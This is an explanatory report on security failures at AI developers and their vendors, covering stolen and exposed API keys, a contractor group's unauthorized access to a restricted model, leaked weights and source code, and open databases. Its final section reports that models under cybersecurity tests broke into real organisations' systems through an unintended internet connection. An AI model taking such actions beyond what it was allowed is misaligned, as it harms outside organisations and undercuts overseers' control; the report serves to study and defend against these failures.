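TechRadar reported that some of the keys still worked nearly five months later. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some and found them valid, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

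LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after the March attack, with separate environments for each stage, and began moving to short-lived credentials. But on 21 October it released another poisoned version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the company's own pipeline published it to PyPI and to the registries that hold its prebuilt images. In March the attackers had bypassed the pipeline, and pinned images had protected customers. Short-lived credentials make a stolen password less useful, but they help little if an attacker controls the system that uses them.

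### Vendors that hold their customers' keys

Many companies use AI models through intermediaries that test, monitor or run the models for them. An intermediary often needs its customers' API keys to do this, so one break-in can expose many customers' keys. Criminals want these keys for "LLMjacking", which means stealing access to AI models and reselling it while the victim pays. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) cites a warning from Google and Mandiant that some victims have run up bills of more than $100,000 in a day.

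#### Braintrust

Braintrust sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI models, and it stored the API keys its customers used to access those models. Someone got into one of its Amazon Web Services cloud accounts. The account probably gave access to the keys, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Braintrust discovered the intrusion on 4 May 2026 after a report of suspicious behaviour and emailed its customers the next day. It locked the account, replaced its internal secrets and asked every customer to replace any key it had stored there.

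Braintrust confirmed that one customer was affected, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage. Yet TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach* reports that a spokesperson confirmed a "security incident" but said there was "no evidence of a breach at this time". The distinction probably mattered little to any customer whose key was stolen. Braintrust's advice to replace keys was sensible either way, since replacing a key takes little effort and works even if nobody knows whether it was stolen.

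The model providers had little chance to notice the theft. Requests made with a stolen key come from a paying customer's account, and at first the only sign may be a sudden jump in that customer's usage.

#### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs and trains open models, whose weights anyone can download, for more than 10,000 customers. It held billing records, datasets, customers' models and the secrets that customers' programs used to reach other services.

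On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials. The intruder had read the settings of some customers' evaluation jobs, where those customers had stored API keys and tokens. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials (David, 2026). David, a security engineer, compared the notices from Fireworks and its customers in *Fireworks AI Breach*.

The second intrusion came through one of Fireworks' vendors, a cloud company that hosted its research machines. Attackers breached the vendor on 23 October. The next day they moved from there to Fireworks' development machines and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to 杨.

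Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had found no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. By 9 November, after hiring outside investigators, it reported that the intruder had reached billing information and, for a limited number of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. The first bulletin may have been correct when Fireworks wrote it, because the second intrusion came later. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the culprits as a well-known, financially motivated group.

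The taking of the weights is the closest any of these cases comes to the theft of a model. "Incomplete" could mean that training was unfinished or that the thief got only some of the files, and the value of the loss depends heavily on which meaning is correct.

Fireworks cancelled the affected credentials, tightened its networks and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. Three of those customers traced incidents of their own to it:

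| Customer | What it had given Fireworks | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Access to a cloud storage area built for Fireworks | An intruder took driver's licence data on 7 October |
| Cursor | A key to stored records of its coding agent's work | Credentials in the records led to a tampered software extension on 29 October |
| Notion | Transcripts of users' chats with its AI | Transcripts were in the stolen data; Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November |

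Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and began containing it on 6 October, but an intruder still used valid Fireworks credentials to read Uber's data the next day. Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (Bureau of AI, 2026) reports that early notices covered at least 7,870 people in three states. The total later passed 149,000, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026).

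The effects of the breach spread furthest through Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. The records Cursor shared with Fireworks contained credentials that nobody had removed. Those credentials led to Cursor's servers distributing a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours. A programmer could have installed a corrupted copy of an Anthropic product because of a break-in at a company that neither the programmer nor Anthropic had hired to supply it.

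Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how slowly a customer may learn what data it has lost. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion, which makes shared notebooks, about a small set of stolen data that turned out to be artificial test material. Notion disconnected Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there a day later. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved. By 8 November Notion had the final dataset and found chat transcripts in it, and the next day it contacted the affected customers, who made up less than 1% of workspaces. Disconnecting Fireworks early was a good decision on the evidence Notion had, but it couldn't recover data that had already been stolen.

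Most of the transcripts carried no label showing who had written them, but Notion still advised people to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat. Fireworks had found no evidence of leaked prompts or answers from its service for running models, which by default kept no such data. The two companies' statements can both be true, because Notion had also used Fireworks to classify chats for a feature that showed customers how they used AI, and those transcripts were presumably stored.

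David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to all three customers' incidents. The dates are consistent with one, and each company points to Fireworks, but more than one group may have had the stolen keys.

WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, which supply services to software developers, also disclosed hacks in autumn 2026. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, connects these hacks with the wider theft of AI access tokens for LLMjacking and with attackers' growing use of AI tools.

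### What a breach notice can establish

A good set of notices can show how one failure led to another. The evidence is strongest for LiteLLM, where the package's makers, the store that distributed it and an outside user each recorded the events of the same morning. Customers who ran the official image, with its pinned packages, used the same software on the same day and were unaffected, so automatic updating was clearly part of the cause. Perrow complained that investigators neglect this kind of comparison. The Mixpanel notices establish little more than that text messages came first and an export followed.

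Notices can't show how common such breaches are, because nobody publishes how many vendors hold AI developers' data or how many of them had no breach.

The public cases are also unrepresentative. American states require companies to notify people whose sensitive personal data is stolen, which is why there are formal letters about Uber's drivers and Mercor's specialists. A vendor that loses a lab's scoring guides may have to tell only the lab. Public cases therefore probably overstate the share of thefts that involve names and identity documents, and understate the share that involve training methods. Many victims also stay silent or never find out. Mercor had called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by LiteLLM, and very few of the others gave comparable accounts.

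OpenAI told its users that the Mixpanel incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", and Notion used nearly the same words about Fireworks. A worried customer can infer from this that the intruder didn't get into the main database. But the phrase, like the term "vendor breach", describes only where the failure happened and leaves out OpenAI's decision to share its users' names with Mixpanel.

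When keys are stolen, it is hard to say where the breach took place. The intruder who got into Fireworks could then open storage that belonged to Cursor and Uber, using access that those companies had granted. Calling this a breach of Fireworks' systems is accurate but leaves out the exposure of Cursor's and Uber's storage. OpenAI also treated the Mixpanel breach as more than Mixpanel's problem, since it dropped the vendor and raised its security requirements for all the others.

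## Cases in which contractors, partners and staff misused or exposed access

Unlike the intruders at Fireworks and Braintrust, who needed other people's credentials, contractors, partners and employees have their own. In the cases below, people with legitimate access either went further than the developer intended or left a key where strangers could get it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. It instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch*, the programme had 12 launch partners,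 including Anthropic, and about 40 further organisations.

That makes roughly 50 outside organisations, but nobody has published how many people in them could use the model. The figure of "thousands" is an outsider's estimate from David Lindner, the security chief of a software security company, who was interviewed for *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic also had vendors that helped develop and test its models, and they used a separate system.

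#### What Bloomberg reported

Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left unprotected.

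Bloomberg's source was an unnamed contractor. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes passages from the Bloomberg article saying that this person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that Bloomberg did not name. The group then made "an educated guess" about the model's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. According to the source, the Mercor breach had revealed details of that format.

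Once they had access, the members asked Mythos for harmless things such as simple websites. They avoided security questions, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice the group. The source said the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

The source showed screenshots to Bloomberg and demonstrated the model live. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access shortly before the article appeared. The claims about how the group got access and that it used the model harmlessly depend much more on the word of one person, who had good reason to present the group as curious hobbyists.

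#### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The statement doesn't cover the guess, the Mercor data or the other unreleased models. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it knew how the group got in, or whether it had ended the group's access.

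No outcome of the investigation appears to be public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, responds to different incidents, in which models took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests.

#### What later retellings added

Some details in later reports don't match Bloomberg's. Fortune (2026) dated the access to February but also placed it on the day of the model's debut, which was in April. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* credits Bloomberg with the claim that the intruders exploited shared accounts and API keys at vendors that do penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Neither appears in the passages on Slashdot. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, an executive at another security firm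 says that the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". The group could plausibly have acted on its guess that way, but Bloomberg's source spoke only of a location.

The word "leaked" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article can also mislead, because none of these reports suggests that anyone copied the model's weights. Anthropic or its vendor could therefore still end the access.

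#### Why a guess was enough

An address doesn't grant access by itself, so if guessing the model's address was enough, the system there must have accepted permissions the contractor already had. The vendor's environment may have had access to Anthropic's models as a group, which Mythos joined when it went live. Or the vendor may have been meant to have Mythos, but the contractor was not authorized to use it. The reported access to many other unreleased models fits the first explanation slightly better. In that case, the contractor misused a permission that someone had already made far broader than the work required.

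In *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, Hart (2026) argues that Anthropic should have anticipated the Mythos breach because the Mercor breach was public knowledge before Mythos was announced. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that the industry had been dealing with failures of this kind for 20 years. Changing the format of the addresses would have helped little, since people who search for such details all day would probably have found the new format. Checking each user's permission for each model would have made the address useless to them.

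Hart also complains that a reporter uncovered the access even though Anthropic could log and track the model's use. This complaint is fairer if the vendor had no work to do on Mythos, because any request from its environment should then have raised an alarm. If the vendor was testing Mythos, a few people building websites would have been much harder to pick out.

### METR's stolen key

Evaluators can lose credentials even when their own staff are honest. In March 2026, a thief took an API key from METR and used up about $600,000 worth of credits. METR (2026) described the theft in detail on 31 August.

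A METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlled them through a web page. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the page, meaning that an AI wrote most of the code. Visitors were supposed to log in through Google, but a fail-open flaw let everyone in when the login check stopped working. The page was open to anyone on the internet for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. They also added their own login key to the server so they could return, and they used the stolen credentials for the next three weeks.

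The spending averaged almost $29,000 a day, and METR gives several reasons for missing it. Its evaluations routinely involve heavy model use and produce many meaningless error messages, so staff had learned to ignore both. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer was refusing because METR had exceeded its limits. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. This is a small example of the problem Anderson described, in which one party controls the protection and another bears the loss.

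METR hasn't said when it noticed. Staff eventually realised that the increase in usage didn't come from an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. They cut off the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and told the developer. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on personal machines and added spending alerts to keys where it can.

METR limited the loss by applying least privilege, separating its credentials by sensitivity. This researcher's key worked only for models that anyone could pay to use. The keys to unreleased models, and to models without their safeguards, were behind separate barriers, and METR and its security consultants found no sign that the thief had reached them.

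In May a second group of attackers, or possibly the same one, went after METR more systematically. Someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money, and might want access to the most advanced models. METR watched them use AI agents to look for flaws, try lists of stolen passwords, request access tokens and send its staff phishing messages. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) reports that nobody has linked the attacks to a known group.

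In May, METR's public website for reading test transcripts had a bug that could expose unpublished results, and its database mistakenly included some data from sensitive models. The attackers tried that part of the site in passing but apparently never found the bug. An independent researcher found and reported it, and METR paid a reward. METR had taken the faulty part offline after the tip-off, then restored it a few days later without noticing anything wrong.

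### xAI's keys in public code

In 2025, people twice published keys to the private models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the first case, a member of xAI's technical staff posted code on GitHub that contained a key. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, detected the key on 2 March and automatically emailed the staff member. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly, according to BeyondMachines. The code was removed shortly afterwards.

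Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private and unreleased models. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported that some of them appeared to have been made for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X. We can't tell from the number of accessible models whether any outsider used the key.

The scanner found the key on the first day, but it sent the warning to the person who had published the key, who may never have read it. The security team responded quickly when GitGuardian later contacted them. Warning the company that issued a key is much more useful than warning the person who published it, because the company can cancel the key even if that person doesn't respond.

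On 13 July, Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, put a script containing the second key on GitHub. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, including a version of Grok 4 that xAI had created four days earlier. GitGuardian sent another warning, and this time the script was removed promptly. But the key still worked, according to TechNadu's *Marko Elez DOGE API Key Leak Exposes Access to 52 LLMs*, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

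Such mistakes are also common outside AI. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had exposed keys to government cloud accounts in the same way.

### Recipients who passed on the weights

Anthropic and xAI could at least cut off anyone using their models. A developer that shares its model weights loses that ability, as two older cases show.

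In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a link to a complete copy on the forum 4chan. The files presumably came from an approved recipient, but nobody has publicly identified the person. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the files, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta evidently didn't regard the leak as a disaster, since it kept sharing the models with researchers and in July released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

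The second case involved the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a surprisingly capable model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The copy was quantised, meaning compressed by storing its numbers less precisely. It also carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that let Mistral recognise the model as its own.

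If a developer puts a different watermark in each customer's copy of a model, it can tell which customer a leak came from. Watermarking can't undo a leak, but it might well deter an enthusiastic employee who would otherwise expect to stay anonymous. It would do less to deter someone who didn't mind being caught.

### Four kinds of credential failure

An outsider can steal a credential, or its holder can share it. The holder can also expose it by accidentally leaving it where others can read it, which may do no harm if nobody finds it in time. Finally, the holder can keep the credential to themselves but use it for something the developer never agreed to. The credential is valid in all four cases, so developers need controls other than the access check to tell them apart.

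| Kind of failure | Example | What can prevent it | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | METR's key | Keeping keys off personal machines; short expiry dates | A jump in spending; use from an unfamiliar place |
| Shared | Northgate's contractor and friends | Hardware keys, which are hard to copy; a separate account for each person | One account in use in several places at once |
| Exposed | xAI's two keys | Software that refuses to publish code containing a secret | Scans of public code |
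| Properly held but misused | The leaked Mistral model | Separate permission for each model; keeping the weights on the developer's servers | Logs of who used which model; watermarks |

Multi-factor authentication is missing from the table because it rarely applies to API keys, and a contractor who wants to let a friend in can read out the code from their phone. A hardware key makes sharing harder because the friend would need the physical key, but the contractor could still log in and let the friend use the session.

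The Mythos case belongs in the last row and perhaps also in the second. According to Bloomberg, the contractor's permissions were genuine, and the group used them to reach a model it wasn't supposed to have. SiliconANGLE reports that the group got in with the contractor's credentials. It isn't clear whether the other members had the login themselves or relied on the contractor to open the session. A hardware key might have stopped the other members but would still have let the contractor in.

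After the Mythos report, Summer Fowler recommended strict separation between vendors, short-lived credentials, and logs that record which model a person used and why, in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Separation and logging address what Bloomberg described. Short-lived credentials would have helped only if the contractor's work was over, and the news reports don't settle whether it was. The Next Web calls the contractor "currently employed", while Bloomberg writes that they "have performed contract work" for the company. If the job had ended, cancelling the account on the last day would have prevented the episode.

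Logging each person's reasons for using a model is also harder than it sounds. The contractor could have typed "evaluation" in the box, and building a website is a reasonable test of a model. But a reviewer can compare the names in the log with the list of people assigned to the model, without having to judge anyone's requests.

### Are leaks inevitable once thousands of people have access?

Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the unauthorised use of Mythos "was bound to happen" and became likelier with every organisation that Anthropic added. The likelihood does rise with each organisation, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier calculation for 40 partners. Whether unauthorised use was bound to happen depends on a number that nobody has measured.

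Suppose that 3,000 people have access and that each of them independently has the same small chance, *p*, of causing a leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

If *p* is one in 1,000, the result is 95%, and "inevitable" is a fair description. If *p* is one in 10,000, the result is 26%, and at one in 100,000 it is 3%. In effect, Lindner is claiming that at least about one person in a thousand would leak access within a year. That could be true, given how often people borrow logins and leave keys in code. But *p* also depends on the developer, because a person who can't copy a credential or reach a model outside their assignment has fewer ways to cause a leak.

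The Mythos case is poor evidence for the claim. The group got in through the system for vendors, and the news agency AFP, in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, says Anthropic has only a small number of vendors. None of the reports traced the access to the Glasswing companies, where Lindner's thousands of users worked. The access also began on the first day, before a large pool of users had much time to make mistakes. But a leak from a Glasswing company could easily have gone unnoticed, since this one came to light only because a member of the group talked to a reporter.

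LLaMA fits the claim better. Meta sent complete copies to many people, and a single recipient was enough to make the files public. But Meta was trying to share the model with researchers, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its leaked model "quite openly". Neither company protected these weights as it would have protected a model it considered dangerous, so we can't infer from these leaks how often a carefully protected model would get out.

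Lindner added that if a random Discord group could get into Mythos, China already had. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) similarly asks why anyone should assume that Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not. These agencies could presumably recruit a contractor, and they would be less likely than the Discord group to show Bloomberg their access. But neither Lindner nor Daring Fireball offers evidence that any government actually got in. Pia Hüsch, a researcher at RUSI, drew a more careful conclusion, telling Hart that the episode shows how many people could gain such access without much technical skill.

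Even if some leak is nearly certain, a developer that keeps the weights can limit how long each one lasts. With 3,000 users and a yearly risk of one in 1,000 for each user, it should expect about three leaks a year. If each lasts three weeks, as the misuse of METR's key did, outsiders have access for a total of 63 days, compared with at most three days if the developer cuts off each leak within a day. Spotting the leak quickly would have helped Meta much less, because by then other people had the files.

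## Cases in which files and services were left open by mistake

In the cases below, AI developers had set their own systems to give files to anyone who asked. A stranger who knew where to look could get the files without a stolen key or a contractor's login.

### Anthropic's content system

The case of Northgate's engineer, who put draft announcements in a folder that was public by default, closely resembles a real one at Anthropic. The company kept the posts, images and documents for its website in an external content management system (CMS), a tool for storing and publishing web pages. Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) that every file staff uploaded was public unless somebody marked it private. The system answered requests about its files without requiring a login, so anyone who knew how to send such a request could open drafts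 that Anthropic had never put on its site.

Nolan, a reporter at Fortune, found the files, according to Quartz. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted close to 3,000 that Anthropic had not published. Many were leftover banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement in which Anthropic described Claude Mythos as its most capable model yet. Other files gave details of an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

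Fortune told Anthropic about the open files on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic closed access that day. Neither said how long the files had been open or whether anyone else had downloaded them. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had played no part. It described the material as early drafts that didn't involve customer data or its core infrastructure. The harm seems small, since Anthropic announced the model 12 days later.

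### The Claude Code source code

The second leak came within a week and exposed much more. Claude Code consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Programmers could download the harness from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Before each release, a build tool "minifies" the code by removing comments and shortening names, so the program runs normally but is hard to read. The tool can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the minified code back to the original.

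Anthropic's build tool, Bun, generates source maps by default. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, the list of files to leave out of the package should have included them but didn't, so version 2.1.88 shipped with a source map.

Accounts differ on where the original code was. Trend Micro reports that the 59.8-megabyte map contained all of it, while Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Both may be true. If strangers could download the archive, Anthropic had made a second mistake by leaving the storage open, and withdrawing the package wouldn't have closed it.

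The leak covered about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. The files revealed model codenames, at least eight unreleased features, and how Anthropic inserts fake tool descriptions to spoil the data of rivals who try to train models on Claude's traffic. The leak didn't include model weights, and Anthropic said it involved no customer data or credentials. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026) points out that the package contained only one product, although some people online claimed that Anthropic had leaked all its internal code.

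The same analysis used npm's records to date the release to 22:36 UTC on 30 March. The next version followed about 25 hours later. In between, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the map and posted about it on X, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the version and sent takedown notices, but it couldn't recover the copies, just as Meta couldn't with LLaMA. By 1 April criminals were offering malware disguised as the leaked code. Trend Micro thinks the same group had been disguising malware as other popular programs since February.

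The original names and comments in the leaked Claude Code source make its half a million lines far easier to understand, and they showed competitors what Anthropic was planning. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) thought the loss was not serious, arguing that anyone who wanted the code already had it in minified form, with the model's instructions in readable text. That is a fair point about the released features. Another commenter worried that attackers could now see where the product's defenses against prompt injection are. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model reads.

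### DeepSeek's database

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous for a model that rivalled the best American ones at low cost. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked DeepSeek's security from outside and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could query without a password.

The database held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database, and perhaps read other files on the server. Wiz only listed what was there, then told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz couldn't tell from the outside how long it had been open, or whether other visitors had done more than list its contents.

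This case was the most harmful to ordinary users, because strangers could read their conversations. It also undid the common precaution of storing API keys carefully, since anyone who can read a log has whatever keys the developer's programs write into it.

In November 2026, researchers found 35,578 apps built with xAI's model Grok that anyone could open without signing in, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). Some of the apps exposed internal data from xAI.

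### Microsoft's sharing link

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link to download them from Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a token that gave access to anyone who used it. Azure lets the creator of such a token choose which files it covers, what its user may do and when it expires. This one mistakenly allowed full control of the whole storage account.

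The account held 38 terabytes of other data, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people. With full control of the account, a stranger could also have replaced the models with altered ones. Models in that file format can run code when a program loads them, so a supply-chain attack could have affected everyone who trusted Microsoft's page.

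The token was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day somebody changed the expiry date to 2051. Wiz found the token on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, almost three years after it first appeared online.

Microsoft (2023) confirmed most of this and added that its scanner had already detected the link, but that the finding had been dismissed as a false alarm. It said no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk. This is a little surprising because Wiz had found passwords to Microsoft services, but the owners of both computers had left the company by then, so the passwords may no longer have worked.

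### Why working access controls did not help

Microsoft correctly stressed that its storage service had no flaw. The token granted full control of the account, so the service allowed full access, and a more reliable access check would have done the same. Multi-factor authentication can't protect files that are available without a login, and encryption can't protect them if the server decrypts them for everyone the settings admit.

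These overly open settings survive because they don't stop anyone from working, so nobody reports them, whereas someone locked out by an overly strict setting will complain. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless somebody has explicitly granted it. A mistake then usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly.

Anthropic's two systems both released files by default. Files in the CMS were public unless someone marked them private, and files in the build went into the package unless a rule excluded them. InfoQ notes that the package could instead have used a list of approved files. Such a list would have kept the source map out even if nobody had thought about source maps. If CMS files were private by default, staff would have to approve every picture they wanted on the website, which may be why a publishing tool makes files public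 by default.

In the Microsoft case, somebody chose the permissions rather than leaving a default in place. But as in the two Anthropic cases, private material was stored alongside things the company meant to share. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything shared with outsiders, so that an over-broad link exposes only public files. A developer has no reason to keep its most valuable weights in a system made for publishing, so the Anthropic leaks are weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights.

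A second check before release might have caught each mistake, and so might a test from an outsider's position:

| Case | What granted access | Possible second check | Possible test from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CMS | Files were public unless marked private | Compare the open files with the published pages | Request the files without logging in |
| Claude Code | The build made a source map and no rule excluded it | Block any file that isn't on an approved list | Open the finished package as a customer would |
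| DeepSeek | The database required no password | Approve each service before it goes on the internet | Try to connect from another network |
| Microsoft | The link covered the whole account | Have a second person review dismissed alerts | Open the link and list everything it reaches |

The outside test is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on the settings page being right. Microsoft's storage account looked private to anyone who inspected it, since Azure kept no list of the tokens people had created. Opening the link would have revealed the problem at once. (A similar test, run from the inside, can show whether an evaluation environment is able to reach the internet.)

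Outsiders eventually ran the test in all four cases and disclosed what they found. A thief would have kept quiet, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often someone hostile finds exposed files or services first. Nolan adds that AI coding tools now make the search easier, because they can scan large collections of public files and spot patterns in the names.

### Human error or a weak release process?

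Anthropic attributed both of its leaks to human error. It called the second "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". In Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026), Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, compares the release process at a large company to a vault that needs several keys. He says that at Anthropic a single misconfiguration or misclick seems to have been enough to cause the leak.

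Paz also suspected that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had. If the safeguards ran as usual, they weren't capable of stopping the file, which suggests a weakness in the release process rather than a shortcut by the employee.

Anthropic's staff soon moved towards Paz's view. Paul Smith, the company's chief commercial officer, spoke of "process errors" linked to a very rapid release cycle, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the team had got one of several manual steps wrong. ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* quotes Cherny as saying "it's never an individual's fault". That fits this case well, though "never" is too strong as a general rule, for the reasons given in the discussion of Dekker.

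An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in February 2025 in a similar way to the 2026 leak, which InfoQ reports was the third of its kind. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 April asking it to explain the leaks. Carelessness at one company doesn't explain the pattern very well, because Apple made much the same mistake in late 2025, when it launched a new App Store site with debugging files that let anyone read the site's code.

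The pace of releases matters too. Five versions of Claude Code came out between 30 March and 4 April, or about one a day. Suppose that a person gets a manual step wrong once in 500 releases, which is an invented but respectable rate. Over a year of daily releases, the chance of at least one slip is

1 − (1 − 1/500)³⁶⁵ ≈ 52%

If the person became twice as careful, the chance of a leak would fall to 31%. If they were no more careful than before but an automatic check caught 95% of their slips, it would fall to under 4%. But the check has to be independent of the original mistake. A program that uses the same faulty list of excluded files would pass the package every time.

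A computer can look for source maps in seconds, and InfoQ points out that a trial run of the publishing command would have listed the package's contents. Because checking is so quick, a company would have a weak case for accepting occasional leaks of a product's code in order to move faster. The criticism is not just hindsight, since Anthropic had known about this particular danger for over a year.

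The evidence about the CMS is thinner. Anthropic hasn't explained whether someone set up the whole system wrongly or staff repeatedly forgot to mark individual files as private. These mistakes would call for different remedies, although making files private by default would have helped with either.

At Microsoft, individual choices seem to explain more. Someone gave the link far more access than a download needs, and someone later extended its expiry date by 30 years. Because the link was due to expire, a person had to look at it again and could have narrowed its access then. But Azure set no upper limit on the new date, and the researchers reasonably wanted their download to keep working. Microsoft now advises that such links last an hour or less, which is too short to be useful for a public file. The researchers could have shared the models permanently without a token by putting them in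 a separate public folder.

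## What log reviews found about wrongly connected test environments

A misconfiguration can also cause a breach without a thief. During security tests in 2026, models from several AI developers broke into real organisations' computers because a test environment that should have been sealed had a working internet connection, and nobody noticed for months. Most of the evidence comes from log reviews, in which a developer searches the records of old tests to see what its models did.

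### How the tests came to be online

The environment belonged to Irregular, the vendor that specialises in cybersecurity tests. Many of its tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find hidden information, the flag. Developers usually run these tests with the model's misuse filters off, which is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

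Anthropic told Claude in each prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Neither company has published exactly what each had assumed. Some tests of this kind use the internet on purpose, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers have internet access too. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular's tests typically had internet access, and that the labs and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards.

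Irregular probably built an environment where internet access was normal, while Anthropic wrote prompts for an environment without it. As with the Northgate key, each organisation relied on an assumption about the other. Trying to open a public website from inside the environment would have exposed the mismatch in seconds.

Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. (A transcript records a whole run, including the model's commands, their results and the reasoning it writes between actions.)

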